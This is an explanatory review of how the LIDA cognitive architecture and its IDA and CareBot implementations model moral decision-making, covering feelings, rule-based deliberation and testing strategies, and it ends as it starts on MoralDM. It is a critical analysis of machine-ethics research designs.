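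The proposed speed also limits what an alarm can respond to. If people need at least 80 milliseconds to recognise a stimulus, an alarm that acts within 50 must rely on something cruder than ordinary recognition, unless the 50 milliseconds exclude the time recognition takes. Wallach and colleagues point to a pathway in people that bypasses the sensory cortex. Such a pathway may be good enough to make a robot freeze, but it probably would not distinguish a cry of pain from a shriek of laughter. The ordinary cycle is therefore better suited to handling a call for help, because it can bring in memories of who is on the stairs.

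### How attention teaches the agent

A LIDA agent is meant to learn from every broadcast. It adds new nodes, links, memories and templates on the slightest justification, strengthens the ones that come up again, and lets the rest decay. The designers distinguish four forms of learning:

- Perceptual learning changes what the agent recognises, and which feelings it connects with it.
- Episodic learning records events.
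- Procedural learning adds action templates and adjusts their strengths.
- Attentional learning would change what the agent notices, but in 2010 nobody had designed it.

Strong feelings speed up learning, although very strong ones interfere with it.

A value begins as a link between a feeling and something the agent perceives in the same cycle. If a robot hears a shout and sees that someone is hurt, it may link shouts with distress. The link soon fades unless it receives attention, and it grows stronger each time it receives attention again. The feeling nodes soon reach a ceiling and change very little, so the links must hold most of what the agent learns about values.

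In the tutorial's account of procedural learning, a result is desirable if the feelings associated with it are positive overall, and the template that led to it becomes stronger. If the feelings are negative overall, the template becomes weaker. When the robot reaches the stairs and helps the neighbour up, relief and thanks will make it quicker to help next time.

The robot can also learn the wrong lesson from this rule. Suppose it shuts the kitchen door instead. It no longer hears the shouting, its distress fades, and relief follows, so the action counts as a success under LIDA's rule. To prevent this, a designer would have to give the robot another feeling, such as guilt about the neighbour who is still lying there, and make sure the feeling arose soon enough to count as part of the result.

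A template's strength, or base-level activation, also combines two different measures. Franklin and colleagues intend it to show how likely an action is to achieve its expected result, but they also lower it when the result feels bad. An insult that reliably hurts people should have a high activation if the number measures likelihood, but a low one if it measures value. A single number can't represent both, so a programmer would probably need to store them separately.

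### Prejudice

LIDA's way of learning could strengthen the prejudice against outsiders that Wallach and colleagues see as a risk of quick judgments. If a stranger once frightened the robot, its fear makes the memory more likely to receive attention, which in turn strengthens the memory. The link between strangers and fear can therefore grow even if no stranger ever frightens the robot again. Because an agent can apply a learned fear to similar things, it can also come to fear people who merely look or sound like that stranger. Decay weakens memories, but Franklin and colleagues say that some items decay so slowly that they never seem to disappear.

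With a prejudice of this kind, fear would make a stranger's cry more noticeable to the robot and then strengthen the templates for keeping away. The robot could also neglect strangers if it has learned to link distress only with the voices of its own household. In the earlier example, a stranger's cry would then reach 0.5 and lose to the pipe. Because learning requires a broadcast, the robot would learn nothing from the cry it ignored. This neglect can continue until somebody else notices, whereas a hostile robot would at least have experiences that might correct its hostility.

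Nothing in a single cycle checks whether a feeling is fair. Slower deliberation might, but LIDA starts deliberating mainly when a situation seems new, and the situation may seem familiar to a prejudiced agent.

The cycle gives moral considerations no special place, which helps explain why Wallach and colleagues call the model morally neutral. The neighbour's pain competes with a low battery on strength alone. Franklin and Ramamurthy point out that animals get their basic motivations from evolution, while artificial agents get theirs from their designers. If the designers leave out concern for other people's pain, the robot will ignore the neighbour and the cycle will still run normally.

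### A number in place of a feeling

It is also uncertain whether a node with a number attached can do what a feeling does. Wallach and colleagues ask whether a feeling reduced to a symbol or a formula, with nothing bodily left, would have its full effect on the choice of an action. Franklin and Ramamurthy draw on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who holds that feelings are bodily states that attach to possible responses and so bias the choice between them.

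The robot's lack of a body that feels may not matter for its choice in the kitchen. If the number adds as much to the right coalition and the right template as felt distress would, the robot goes to the stairs. However, a human feeling has many effects at once. It brings back memories, alters what a person learns, and changes how they move, as when someone angry grips a drink can too hard. LIDA's designers have included all of these effects, but only because they knew about them. If human distress has another morally important effect, the number will lack it until somebody identifies and adds it.

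The scale is also a problem because adding up feelings assumes that positive and negative ones can offset each other, which Wallach and colleagues admit may be simplistic. A person may be pleased about finishing a difficult repair and still be fully distressed about the neighbour. In the robot, enough satisfaction with the pipe could make an outcome count as desirable even though the neighbour was still on the floor. The sizes of the numbers matter just as much, since an invented 0.3 for distress determined whether the robot noticed the neighbour at all. A real designer would have to set that figure or rely on training to produce it. Franklin and colleagues wrote in 2014 that feelings were not yet part of the LIDA software, so nobody had been able to test this.

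## How LIDA is designed to deliberate about moral rules

A LIDA agent that acts within a single cognitive cycle has no time to consider whether a rule forbids its action. It needs a volitional decision to do that, which is LIDA's term for a conscious choice reached over many cycles. A driver makes one when planning a route to the airport. Moral dilemmas often require volitional decisions, which Wallach and colleagues expect to take seconds or much longer.

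### Proposers, objectors and a timekeeper

LIDA's designers adopted a theory of the will that the psychologist William James published in 1890. According to Franklin's essay *IDA on Will*, James thought that people act on any idea of an action that comes to mind, unless it provokes an opposing idea or a different proposal. James's example was getting out of bed on a cold winter morning, while Wallach and colleagues use thirst. A thirsty person thinks of orange juice, then thinks that it is too sweet. The person considers beer, but it is too early in the day. The person then remembers that orange juice is more nutritious, has no further objection, and drinks it.

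Baars (1988), in *Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, had already incorporated James's theory into global workspace theory. LIDA's designers then chose attention codelets as the processes that would implement it. For example, when the workspace contains thirst, a proposer codelet builds a coalition around the idea of drinking orange juice. An objector codelet looks for that proposal and builds a coalition around a reason against it, while a supporter codelet does the same with a reason in favour. Each coalition must win the ordinary competition for attention before it can affect the decision, so the agent considers one point at a time.

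When a proposal wins, its broadcast activates an action template for deliberating. The template's first step creates a timekeeper codelet, starts a timer, and writes the proposal into the workspace, where objectors and supporters can find it. An objection stops and resets the timer. A supporting reason or another proposal restarts it from the beginning. If the timer runs out, as it soon does when there are no objections, the proposed action goes to action selection with a high activation, and the agent carries it out unless an emergency intervenes.

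Deliberation in LIDA consists of many quick choices, most of which change the agent's workspace rather than the outside world. This fits the claim that moral decisions use the same mechanisms as other decisions. The main addition is the timekeeper, which the agent would also need for non-moral decisions, such as choosing a drink.

Franklin looked for signs of such a process in Benjamin Libet's experiments on voluntary movement. Libet found that a change in brain activity began 550 milliseconds before people moved, but that they became aware of intending to move only about 200 milliseconds before. He concluded that the brain starts a voluntary act unconsciously, though the person can still veto it. Franklin suggested that the early change marks the moment when a proposer codelet becomes active, and that the timekeeper allows the last 200 milliseconds for an objection. The order of events fits,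 but he had trouble explaining why the first stage lasts longer. The brain might need the extra time to set up the deliberation, but in his model this happens only after the proposal has become conscious. In any case, the experiments are weak support for a model of moral deliberation, because people deciding when to make a simple movement have no reasons to weigh.

### Preventing endless debate

The thirsty person could go back and forth over orange juice indefinitely. Wallach and colleagues give LIDA three ways to prevent this. A proposer, objector or supporter loses some activation each time it brings its idea to attention, which makes it less likely to win again. The timekeeper also allows a little less time at each restart, which the designers call impatience. Finally, a metacognitive process, which monitors the agent's own thinking, could end an overlong debate by choosing an option.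 Nobody had implemented this process by 2010.

Franklin had already designed fading and impatience into IDA, the program that found new postings for sailors. Each of IDA's proposers rates jobs by its own mix of concerns, such as moving costs and arrival dates. If a proposed job draws an objection and no other proposal follows, IDA can keep evaluating jobs to find one that its codelets will accept.

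Impatience favours action over inaction, because the agent does what it has proposed when the timer runs out. An objection that takes a while to recall may therefore come too late. This default works well for a burst pipe, where waiting does damage, but less well for a robot that proposes to throw away someone's old papers, since leaving them for another day would do little harm.

According to the tutorial by Franklin and colleagues, an attention codelet gains base-level activation when its coalitions win, so a successful objection would gain strength under this rule and lose it through fading. The two rules are compatible if the loss is temporary and the gain is lasting. A person might then tire of an objection this afternoon but recall it more readily next month. A programmer would have to store the loss and the gain separately and decide how fast each changes.

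The mechanism seems best suited to decisions that take seconds or minutes. Franklin and colleagues explain that a representation of the current situation can disappear from the workspace within tens of seconds, though it may survive in long-term memory. Someone who spends a week deciding whether to report a colleague would need repeated reminders to bring the question back to attention.

### Whether to copy Photoshop

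The main moral example in the 2010 article is about an employee whose company has bought a licence for Photoshop, an expensive image-editing program. After getting used to it at work, the employee feels an urge to install it on a home computer, but then thinks of the objection that this would be illegal and would be stealing. The employee thinks of using the copy for projects that benefit the company, then admits that it would also serve personal projects, then points out that most of the work would still be for the company.

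In LIDA's terms, a proposer codelet has proposed copying Photoshop, and the agent has started the timer and written the proposal into its workspace. The agent stores the rule "thou shalt not steal" in semantic memory, the part of declarative memory that holds general knowledge. The rule consists of the same kinds of nodes and links that the agent uses to represent objects and people. The agent already associates copying with stealing, so the proposal cues memory to return the rule to the workspace. An objector codelet then forms a coalition with the content "don't copy Photoshop; that would be stealing". If this coalition wins the competition for attention, it stops the timer.

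The rule's only direct effect is to stop the timer. The proposal remains, and the same idea can return a moment later. Supporters can also use rules. The employee might recall a duty to finish a project on time, which would restart the timer in favour of copying.

Finding a relevant rule by association takes little computation, since the agent doesn't have to search through everything it knows. This partly answers the frame problem, which Wallach and colleagues had raised against top-down theories. But the agent can recall only what it has previously connected to the proposal. If it has never linked copying with stealing, this objection doesn't arise, and the agent may copy the program without hesitation.

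The employee ought to consider, among other things, whether it is really stealing to copy a program that the company has paid for, mostly to do the company's work. In the design, a link formed earlier between copying and stealing answers this question before the debate starts. Another objector or supporter could challenge that answer, but only if the agent had also learned something that counted against the link.

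### Two debates in numbers

The following example shows the effect of fading, though the numbers and the exact rule are invented. Each appearance multiplies an idea's strength by 0.7, and an idea with a strength below 0.3 cannot reach attention. For simplicity, the proposal and the objection take turns, and the proposal restarts the timer whenever it returns.

| Turn | Strong urge (1.0), weak rule (0.4) | Weak urge (0.5), strong rule (0.9) |
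|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Appears at 1.0 and falls to 0.7; the timer starts | Appears at 0.5 and falls to 0.35; the timer starts |
| Objection | Appears at 0.4 and falls to 0.28; the timer stops | Appears at 0.9 and falls to 0.63; the timer stops |
| Proposal | Appears at 0.7 and falls to 0.49; the timer restarts | Appears at 0.35 and falls to 0.245; the timer restarts |
| Objection | Is too weak to appear; the timer runs out | Appears at 0.63 and falls to 0.44; the timer stops |
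| Outcome | The employee copies Photoshop | The proposal is too weak to return, and the employee drops the idea |

The employee with the strong urge copies Photoshop without answering the objection that this is stealing. The objection came to mind once and was then too weak to return. With the weak urge, the employee follows the rule, but again without having established that it is right or that it applies to this case.

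A debate between only two ideas does little more than compare their starting strengths, which the agent could have done in one step. Deliberation is more useful when ideas bring up other ideas. In their 2011 article, Wallach and colleagues expect memories, additional rules and relevant exceptions to enter the debate as it continues. For example, an employee who remembered that the licence covered a second computer would have a substantive answer to the objection.

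A poor excuse can overcome the objection as well as a real answer can. Suppose the employee with the weak urge also thinks that most of the work would be for the company, and that this supporting thought starts at 0.8. It can reach attention three times, at 0.8, 0.56 and 0.39, and the proposal can do so twice, which makes five appearances in favour of copying. The objection can appear only four times, at 0.9, 0.63, 0.44 and 0.31, so it runs out first and the employee copies the program. An irrelevant supporting thought that started at 0.8 would have the same effect. Somebody who wants the software badly will probably think of several such excuses.

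### Objections that fade without an answer

The difficulty arises because an idea's activation in LIDA determines how easily the idea comes to attention, and therefore how much it counts in the decision. A good designer would want the agent to stop repeating the same objection after a while, but not necessarily to give that objection less weight.

It may be accurate to model people's objections as fading, since many people have a misgiving, get used to it and go ahead. But Wallach and colleagues also want LIDA to serve as a platform for artificial moral agents, and in a hybrid agent the slow process is meant to check the fast one. If an objection loses because the urge behind the proposal was stronger, that check has failed in the kind of case where it was needed.

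Wallach and colleagues offer some reassurance about objections fading. They write in their 2010 article that highly activated rules outlast weak proposals and force the agent to find more creative proposals that accommodate the objection. For example, the employee might ask the company for a second licence. They add in 2011 that constraints such as the one against killing can stay highly activated because the agent connects them with shame or fear, so it would not easily override them.

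This works for familiar, serious prohibitions when the temptation is weak, but less well when it is strong. It also makes an objection's strength depend on the agent's history, because a rule becomes strong by coming to attention often or by being tied to a powerful feeling. Yet LIDA deliberates mainly in new situations, where the most important objection may be one the agent has never considered. If the household robot, reaching for the neighbour's wrench, noticed that the wrench was holding a gas valve shut, that thought would have no history of reinforcement. It would start out strong only if the robot had learned to fear gas leaks. The safeguard therefore depends on good training, but training prepares the agent least for the new situations in which it most needs to deliberate.

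They also argue that agents have to act in time. Moral deliberation seldom removes every objection, even with plenty of time, and in an emergency the agent may have to accept an incomplete answer. LIDA could include an attention codelet that tracks the deadline and becomes more active as it approaches, which shortens the timer further. This is reasonable when water is running into the flat below. But the employee has no deadline and could ask the company about the licence on Monday. In the example with the strong urge, the objection fades anyway, because fading depends on how often an idea has appeared, not on how urgent the decision is.

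Even when an agent runs out of time, it should not ignore unanswered objections. It could still compare its options in light of every objection it has found, including those it has stopped thinking about. A designer could keep a list of unanswered objections and have the timekeeper check it before any action is taken. But a single unanswered objection could then block every proposal, causing the kind of deadlock that fading was meant to prevent. The metacognitive monitor would be the natural component to resolve this deadlock, but the 2010 article does not explain how it would choose well.

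In 2011, Wallach and colleagues granted that their process is compatible with a "battle of urges" that some people would not call deliberation, but they replied that it counts as deliberation when the competing elements correspond to reasons. The competing elements can indeed be reasons, and the debate can follow the course of an argument. For example, an objector that looks for the claim about company projects can respond that the employee would use the program for personal projects too. But the relation between the two claims affects only which idea comes up next. The outcome depends on which idea lasts longer, and no step checks whether a reason has answered the one before it. Wallach and colleagues themselves asked whether proposers and objectors were too simple to capture how people handle conflicting rules.

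### When a rule becomes a habit

If the agent had to debate every temptation, it would be slow and, because objections fade, unreliable. The design therefore lets it turn a rule it often uses into a fast response. Each time the rule against stealing comes to attention, the agent learns from it. After enough similar cases, it may form a new node in perceptual memory that represents a narrower rule, "don't copy software if you don't have a license for it". As the node grows stronger, it becomes linked to unpleasant feelings. When the agent encounters another tempting program, the node becomes part of its first interpretation of the situation and inhibits the codelets that would have proposed copying, so the idea never comes up.

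This is the clearest account in the LIDA work of how a hybrid agent could turn an explicit rule into something like good character. It also avoids the problem of fading, because a proposal that never reaches attention can't weaken an objection. But the narrower rule depends on what a program's licence permits, which an agent usually can't tell by looking at the program. If the node responds to any expensive program, the agent will stop considering copies that would be legal.

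An agent can also come to treat an action as permitted out of habit. Some licences allow one user to install a program both at the office and at home. An agent that has met enough of these cases can learn a template for copying and use it within a single cycle. As a safeguard, Wallach and colleagues require the agent to have chosen the action volitionally at least once before it can become a habit. The safeguard depends on how well the agent deliberated when it made that choice. An employee who once copied Photoshop because the objection had faded would meet the condition, and if the copying went smoothly several more times, the employee might stop considering whether it was stealing.

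The agent deliberates instead of acting at once when a situation is new, or merely appears new, because no response it has learned fits and one cycle is unlikely to produce a suitable action. The situation keeps the agent's attention, and proposals and objections come to mind by association. This saves effort, because the agent deliberates most where it has the least experience.

Novelty is a poor guide to moral importance, though. An unfamiliar coffee machine may trigger deliberation, while nothing new prompts a manager who has underpaid cleaners for ten years to reconsider their pay. Any codelets that detect signs of harm would therefore have to trigger deliberation in familiar situations too.

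### Imagining an action and learning from it

Moral deliberation often requires imagining what would happen. The 2010 article gives the example of an architect designing a house for a wooded lot while trying to save as many trees as possible. Through training, the architect has learned sequences of internal actions that place rooms at different points on an imagined plan. Other learned sequences evaluate each plan by practical, aesthetic and moral criteria, and the architect then chooses one through a volitional decision. All of this can happen before any trees are cut down, mostly in the workspace, though the architect may also make sketches on paper.

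The agent builds these imagined scenes from the same nodes and links as its model of the real situation. In the 2011 account, each version of a plan may bring objections to attention, and the agent can respond in the next cycle with a small change. For example, an architect whose plan puts the garage where an old oak stands can move the garage and look again.

Objections work better here than in the argument about Photoshop. Moving the garage saves the oak, so the objection about the oak no longer applies, whatever its activation. The employee could similarly imagine requesting a second licence and find that the charge of stealing no longer arose. An agent that revised its proposals this way would be less likely to act while a sound objection remained.

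However, LIDA would need to predict consequences well. An architect can count the trees on a plan, but the employee would have to imagine how a manager might react to the request, or what would happen if everybody in the office took software home. The training would also have to cover the moral criteria. The article describes the evaluating sequences as learned, but gives no example of an agent that learned to judge a plan unfair or humiliating.

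LIDA creates an expectation codelet with each action so that the agent can find out whether it chose well. This is an attention codelet that becomes strongly active if the results differ from what the agent predicted. Once the difference comes to attention, the agent becomes more or less likely to use the same action in similar cases. For example, an architect who expected to save the oak, but sees it damaged when the builders arrive, would learn to leave more space around trees.

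Some consequences take much longer to appear. If the foundations cut through the oak's roots, the tree may not die for several years. The 2010 article does not explain how an expectation codelet would still be monitoring the outcome by then. The agent could later use long-term memory to connect the dead tree with the plan, but it would need a reason to look for the connection.

Wallach and colleagues apply this kind of learning to agents that have included moral considerations in both the choice and the prediction. That condition excludes many ordinary wrongs. The employee who copies Photoshop expects it to run at home, and it does, so the result gives the agent no reason to change its behaviour. Even if the employee also predicted that nobody would suffer, they would not see the software company's loss. A manager who discovered the copy and complained could supply the missing evidence.

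## What was built: IDA, the LIDA software and the CareBot simulation

Before starting on LIDA, Franklin's group at Memphis implemented the debate between proposers and objectors in a program called IDA (Intelligent Distribution Agent), though the program chose jobs to offer sailors rather than settling moral questions. By 2015, the LIDA software could make fast choices but could not deliberate. The group used it to build CareBot, a simulated robot that looks after patients and is the closest the LIDA work has come to a moral agent.

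### IDA and the sailors

The US Navy gives each sailor a new posting at the end of a tour of duty. *An Autonomous Software Agent for Navy Personnel Work* (Franklin, 2003) describes how IDA does the work of detailers, the officials who arrange these moves. The Navy employed about 280 of them. ERCIM News reported that the group also wanted IDA to model human thinking.

A sailor usually writes first, by email, and may ask for a particular base or for more training. IDA looks up the sailor's record, searches the Navy's list of vacancies and drops the jobs that fail a fixed requirement. It then scores each remaining job with a weighted sum:

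fitness = *c*₁*f*₁ + *c*₂*f*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*f*ₙ

Each *f* measures how suitable the job is on one issue, such as moving costs or the policy that sea duty should follow shore duty, and each *c* is the weight of that issue. Suppose, with invented figures, that moving costs and the Navy's urgency each have a weight of 0.4 and the sailor's own preference has 0.2. A job in San Diego gets 0.9 for cost, 0.6 for urgency and 0.2 for preference, for a total of 0.64. A job in Norfolk, where the sailor wants to live, gets 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, for a total of 0.60, so San Diego scores higher. If preference had a weight of 0.4 and the other two had 0.3 each, Norfolk would lead by 0.70 to 0.53.

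IDA then checks the timing by building a scenario in which the sailor leaves the present job, takes leave, travels, perhaps trains, and arrives at the new one. If the new job needs somebody between March and May and the sailor would arrive in July, the gap is two months, and IDA may try another starting date. Once IDA has at least one workable scenario, the proposers begin their debate, and the timekeeper marks a job for offer if nothing opposes it before time runs out. IDA then writes to the sailor, and they can exchange half a dozen messages while negotiating. If they don't reach an agreement, IDA assigns a job anyway.

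By 2003 IDA could do everything a detailer did for one community of sailors, the aircraft technicians, except write the final orders. Two years into the five-year project, the Navy had decided that it wanted a separate agent for each of its more than 300,000 sailors, so detailers tested IDA by playing the part of sailors. Franklin therefore could not report any exchanges with sailors who were really waiting for a posting. He describes typical exchanges but gives no figure for how often IDA offered the job that a detailer would have chosen. IDA is good evidence that the debating mechanism can run inside a program with a practical task, but only weak evidence about the quality of its decisions.

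Sending someone far from home can be a moral matter, but IDA's designers had largely settled how to handle it when they set the weights. Suppose a sailor asks to stay near a sick parent. IDA reads an email by matching it against a few dozen message types with fairly predictable content, so it could probably identify the requested base but not the reason for the request. The parent's illness could then not enter the debate between proposers and objectors.

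### The LIDA software framework

By 2010 Franklin's Cognitive Computing Research Group was writing a software framework to make new LIDA agents easier to build. *Current Projects* defines a framework as a reusable skeleton of a software system. The LIDA framework is written in Java and supplies a standard version of most modules. A developer describes the agent in a configuration file. To add an action, for example, the developer enters the situation it suits, the action itself, the expected result and a starting strength.

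The developer still has to program how the agent senses and moves. *LIDA Software Framework* says that the framework covers "the common, well-understood parts of the architecture" and leaves the task-specific parts to developers. They would have to build anything that detects distress or a broken promise.

*Mind according to LIDA* describes the framework as an implementation of "much of the LIDA model". In 2014, Franklin and colleagues specified that the software could make a choice within a single cycle and had most of the memory modules, but that feelings, most forms of learning, and the internal actions an agent uses to think something through were still only designs. The software therefore supported fewer types of decision than the older IDA, which had run every type that LIDA's designers distinguish, from alarms and habits to volitional decisions.

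The group tested the framework against data from psychology experiments. The simplest of its four test agents watches a light and presses a button when the light turns green. Over thirty runs, its cycle took 283 milliseconds on average, while adults react in about 200. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people are faster mainly because they anticipate the light, which the software could not do. The other three agents reproduced experiments on attention and on whether people perceive events as simultaneous.

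The group tested these agents by comparing them with human results, but the tests concerned the timing of perception and attention. The button-pressing agent also ran without long-term memory or the codelets that piece a situation together, and a moral decision in LIDA would depend heavily on both.

### Four ways to constrain a robot

In *A Construction Manual for Robots' Ethical Systems*, Trappl (2015) introduces a chapter by Tamas Madl and Franklin as "a first attempt" to put moral decision making into LIDA. Madl and Franklin knew of no artificial moral agent that came close to passing a full moral Turing test, and they thought a complete ethical theory was too difficult to program with the methods of the time. But they thought a partial solution was still worthwhile because service robots were already on sale and some could hurt people.

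They propose making the problem smaller. A robot with one job needs only the morality that job requires, and its designers can reduce that further by limiting what the robot can do. Their example is Care-O-Bot, a real robot with a mechanical arm and supports for people who have trouble walking. It had fetched and carried objects in demonstrations.

Designers can limit such a robot at four levels. At the lowest level, they restrict the machine itself, as one team did by capping the force, speed and reach of a home robot. A robot too weak to break someone's arm doesn't need a rule against doing so. The other three levels come from the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman. At the reactive level, where a situation triggers an action directly, designers can leave out dangerous actions, for instance by allowing the arm only small movements. They could also give the robot a negative feeling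 that blocks a harmful action just as it is about to be chosen.

At the deliberative level, the robot would recall rules from memory and use them to compare plans. At the metacognitive level, it would examine the rules themselves. It might simulate a rule in many situations to test it against Kant's categorical imperative, the principle that one should act only on rules one could will everybody to follow. Madl and Franklin considered this infeasible with the computing power and models of thinking then available.

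The physical limits are the easiest to check, because an engineer can measure how hard a robot pushes. But a robot that cannot exert much force can't lift a patient who has slipped under the water in a bath. It can still cause harm that takes no strength, for example by handing over the wrong pills.

Deliberation could cover more cases, but a utilitarian calculation can become unmanageable. Madl and Franklin would therefore limit how many people the robot simulates and how long the calculation runs. If a dilemma exceeded these limits, the robot's feelings would decide, so it would deliberate least about the decisions that affect the most people.

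### Adding rules and rerunning the tests

Madl and Franklin didn't expect designers to get even a small set of constraints right at the first attempt, so they adopted adaptive incrementalism, a strategy Thomas Powers had proposed for machine ethics. Designers begin with a few rules whose consequences they understand, test the system, and then add, change or remove rules as they learn more. They can start without first agreeing on a moral theory.

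A new rule could spoil behaviour that was fine before. To prevent this, Madl and Franklin borrow a method from software engineering, where some programmers write the test for a feature before the feature itself, and rerun all the old tests after every change. For a robot, each test would simulate a situation and list the acceptable and unacceptable outcomes. In a test where somebody falls, the robot would pass if it called for help at once, checked for injuries and vital signs, and called an ambulance if necessary.

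Suppose the developers later add an action that sends the robot to its charger when the battery runs low. They rerun the test with the fall, and the robot goes off to recharge while the patient lies on the floor. The test fails, and the developers know they have to restrict the new action before the robot cares for real patients.

In this example, the robot fails the simulated fall test only if its battery is low. A developer who wrote the test before the robot had a recharging action would have had little reason to include that condition. Developers therefore have to review old tests as well as rerun them. Twenty functions form 190 pairs in which one function might interfere with the other, and some conflicts will involve three functions.

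Madl and Franklin recommend taking test cases from the law, following a suggestion by Peter Asaro, a philosopher who writes about robots. Courts already have workable ideas of responsibility, and legal requirements will probably be the first that robots have to meet. They also recommend UNESCO's casebooks for teaching bioethics, which contain real cases on subjects such as human dignity. A dispute about dignity is much harder than a fall to turn into a simulation with a list of acceptable outcomes, because whoever wrote the list would have to do much of the moral thinking in deciding which outcomes were right.

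Madl and Franklin propose these tests as a way of catching mistakes during development, and they are sensible for that purpose. But passing them all is little evidence of how a robot would behave in situations its developers didn't think of, because they have adjusted it until it passed. Only cases they hadn't used while adjusting it would show how well it generalises. Madl and Franklin report no results from running such tests on CareBot.

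They also suggest running the tests while the robot is in service, with a switch that turns it off as soon as it fails one. This would help with a robot that keeps learning, because a habit it picked up on the ward could undo something that worked in the laboratory. But turning off a care robot isn't always safe. A patient may be leaning on it or waiting for it to bring medicine, so the shutdown would need moral tests too.

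### CareBot chooses between two patients

CareBot is a program that moves around a simple two-dimensional map containing elderly or disabled patients, a kitchen, a medicine cabinet, a power outlet, and food, drinks and medication to carry. Its main goal is to keep the patients healthy and help them with daily tasks while keeping itself charged and avoiding collisions. It can also notice that a patient has no vital signs and alert a caregiver. Madl and Franklin constrained it at the two lower levels by limiting its speed, allowing it to carry only light objects, and designing its perception and its store of actions for this one small world.

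In the main example, CareBot has brought food to patient 2 and is standing beside him when patient 3 calls out. Its battery is full, so it doesn't need to recharge. One coalition contains patient 2, who is hungry and within reach, and the goal of giving him the food. A second contains patient 3 and the call. The two coalitions compete for attention. The first is stronger, so CareBot hands over the food.

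If the call signals a medical emergency, an emergency detector should make the second coalition much stronger. That coalition would then win, and CareBot would attend to the other patient instead, while the hungry patient could wait a few minutes.

Both outcomes seem right, and the LIDA software could make this kind of fast choice within a single cycle. But CareBot, though at least partly implemented, has not been tested. Madl and Franklin infer from its design that the food would "presumably" win and that CareBot would "presumably" hand it over. They give no performance figures, such as how often CareBot went to the right patient or how many emergencies it missed, and they don't compare it with a simpler program.

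The simulation is also much easier to handle than a real ward. CareBot starts out knowing who the patients are and where they are, and the sounds it hears need no advanced processing. On a real ward, it would have to tell a patient who is choking from one who wants the window open, and a patient in serious trouble may make hardly any noise.

How far the choice is a moral one is debatable. It affects two people's welfare, which would be enough under the broad definition that Wallach and colleagues used in 2011. But CareBot uses no moral rule and does not represent the patients as having claims on it. It goes to the emergency because its designers made that signal strong, an engineering choice like giving it slow motors. In Moor's classification, this puts it closer to the autopilot than to an explicit ethical agent. A rule that put emergencies first would probably have produced the same two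 outcomes in a much simpler system.

### The diabetic patient's dessert

Madl and Franklin then extend the example to a case where CareBot could do harm. The patient waiting for food is now diabetic and has asked for a very sugary dessert, which could be very dangerous for him to eat. The CareBot they built does not handle this case, and they are describing what further programming might achieve.

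The simpler of their two solutions uses feelings. Detectors for sugary food would activate a node for concern, which would favour an action such as calling a caregiver or a doctor. CareBot could choose this action in a single cycle. The caregiver could then explain the danger to the patient or suggest something else to eat.

However, the detectors they describe respond to the food, not to the person about to eat it. Unless the designers also linked concern to the patient's diabetes, CareBot would raise the alarm over any patient's dessert. The link would have to be fairly subtle, because a diabetic whose blood sugar has dropped too low needs sugar quickly, and a robot that withheld it could do serious harm. The solution also gives little weight to the wishes of the patient, who asked for the dessert and may know perfectly well what it will do to him.

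CareBot would consider his wishes only if it couldn't reach anyone. It would then have to weigh giving him the food, out of respect for his autonomy, against asking him to wait, for the sake of his health. Madl and Franklin assign this decision to LIDA's slow process. CareBot would simulate both actions in a part of the workspace they call the "virtual window", using its knowledge of sugar and diabetes to predict the results, and then make a volitional decision.

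CareBot could do none of this because its designers had not implemented stored moral rules or the simulation of consequences, and LIDA, unlike IDA, had no volitional decision-making. Madl and Franklin add that the virtual window and the internal actions it requires were not developed well enough for such a comparison. They also don't explain how CareBot should weigh the patient's autonomy against his health, which even an accurate prediction of the dessert's effect on his blood sugar would not settle.

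### What existed in 2010 and in 2015

The table compares Wallach and colleagues' 2010 account with the position in 2015. The 2015 entry on feelings also draws on what Franklin and colleagues wrote in 2014.

| Component | 2010 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast choice | Designed; parts of LIDA were running | Implemented, and used in CareBot |
| Feelings | Designed as nodes in perceptual memory | Not in the general software in 2014; a "concern" node proposed for care robots |
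| Stored rules | Designed, with the rule against stealing as the example | The memory for them existed, but CareBot had no moral rules in it |
| Deliberation | Designed for LIDA; had run in IDA, about jobs | Not implemented in LIDA |
| Theory of mind | Absent, though perhaps possible with existing parts | A proposed mechanism |
| Metacognition | Not implemented | Beyond what the software supported |

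In those five years, only fast choice went from a design to running software in an agent with a morally relevant task. CareBot still could not check its fast choices against rules. Even the fast process was incomplete, because CareBot's priorities came from strengths its designers assigned to goals and signals rather than from feelings.

Theory of mind would be important for a care robot. To choose between the diabetic's autonomy and his health, CareBot would have to find out whether he understands the risk. If he has forgotten that he is diabetic, granting his request does not respect his autonomy in the same way.

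### LIDA after 2015

In 2014 and 2015, the group wrote that work was underway to run LIDA on a PR2, a robot made by Willow Garage. Until then, LIDA had controlled only software agents. The group planned to connect it to the Robot Operating System, a widely used set of programs for controlling robots. A PR2 that could fetch a drink would have moved the CareBot example from a two-dimensional map to a physical robot, but the example would still have lacked deliberation.

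The Cognitive Computing Research Group's own list of publications, *Papers*, runs to 2023, and no title on it mentions the PR2. The closest are two papers on spatial memory by Madl, Franklin and others. The 2016 paper is about making LIDA's spatial memory work in the real world, and the 2018 paper covers spatial memory in brains and robots. A care robot needs to know where things are, but that ability has no special connection with morality.

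Four titles on the list concern moral decisions: a chapter in *Moral Machines*, which the group dates to 2008, the articles of 2010 and 2011 with Wallach and Allen, and the CareBot chapter of 2015. No later title concerns moral decisions, CareBot or the diabetic's dessert. The group kept developing LIDA, and published on how an agent could learn the meaning of monkeys' alarm calls, on the self, on long-term intentions, and on how an agent could describe what it is conscious of. Some of this work could be useful to a moral agent, as could the system of motivation that McCall and colleagues described in 2020.

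## MoralDM: rules and analogies tested against human judgments

MoralDM is a program that takes a description of a moral dilemma and picks one of the options. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues built it at Northwestern University and described it in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (2008). Unlike CareBot, it had a stated measure of success, because the researchers compared its choices with the answers people had given in psychology experiments. The program is a hybrid in which one part applies rules that the researchers wrote and another copies decisions from cases the program has already solved. It has no feelings or senses and does not act on its choices, so it models far less of the mind than LIDA is meant to.

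### Protected values

In a study published in 1999, the psychologists Ritov and Baron asked participants to consider a convoy of food trucks heading for a refugee camp during a famine. Redirecting the convoy to a second camp with even more refugees would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die as a result. Participants tended to leave the convoy alone, even though redirecting it would save more lives.

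One explanation is that they held a protected value, which psychologists also call a sacred value and which people refuse to trade off against other goods. Someone with a protected value against causing death objects to redirecting the trucks, however many people die in total. Baron and Spranca had argued in 1997 that such people pay less attention to quantities and would rather do nothing than violate the value, even if doing nothing leads to a worse outcome.

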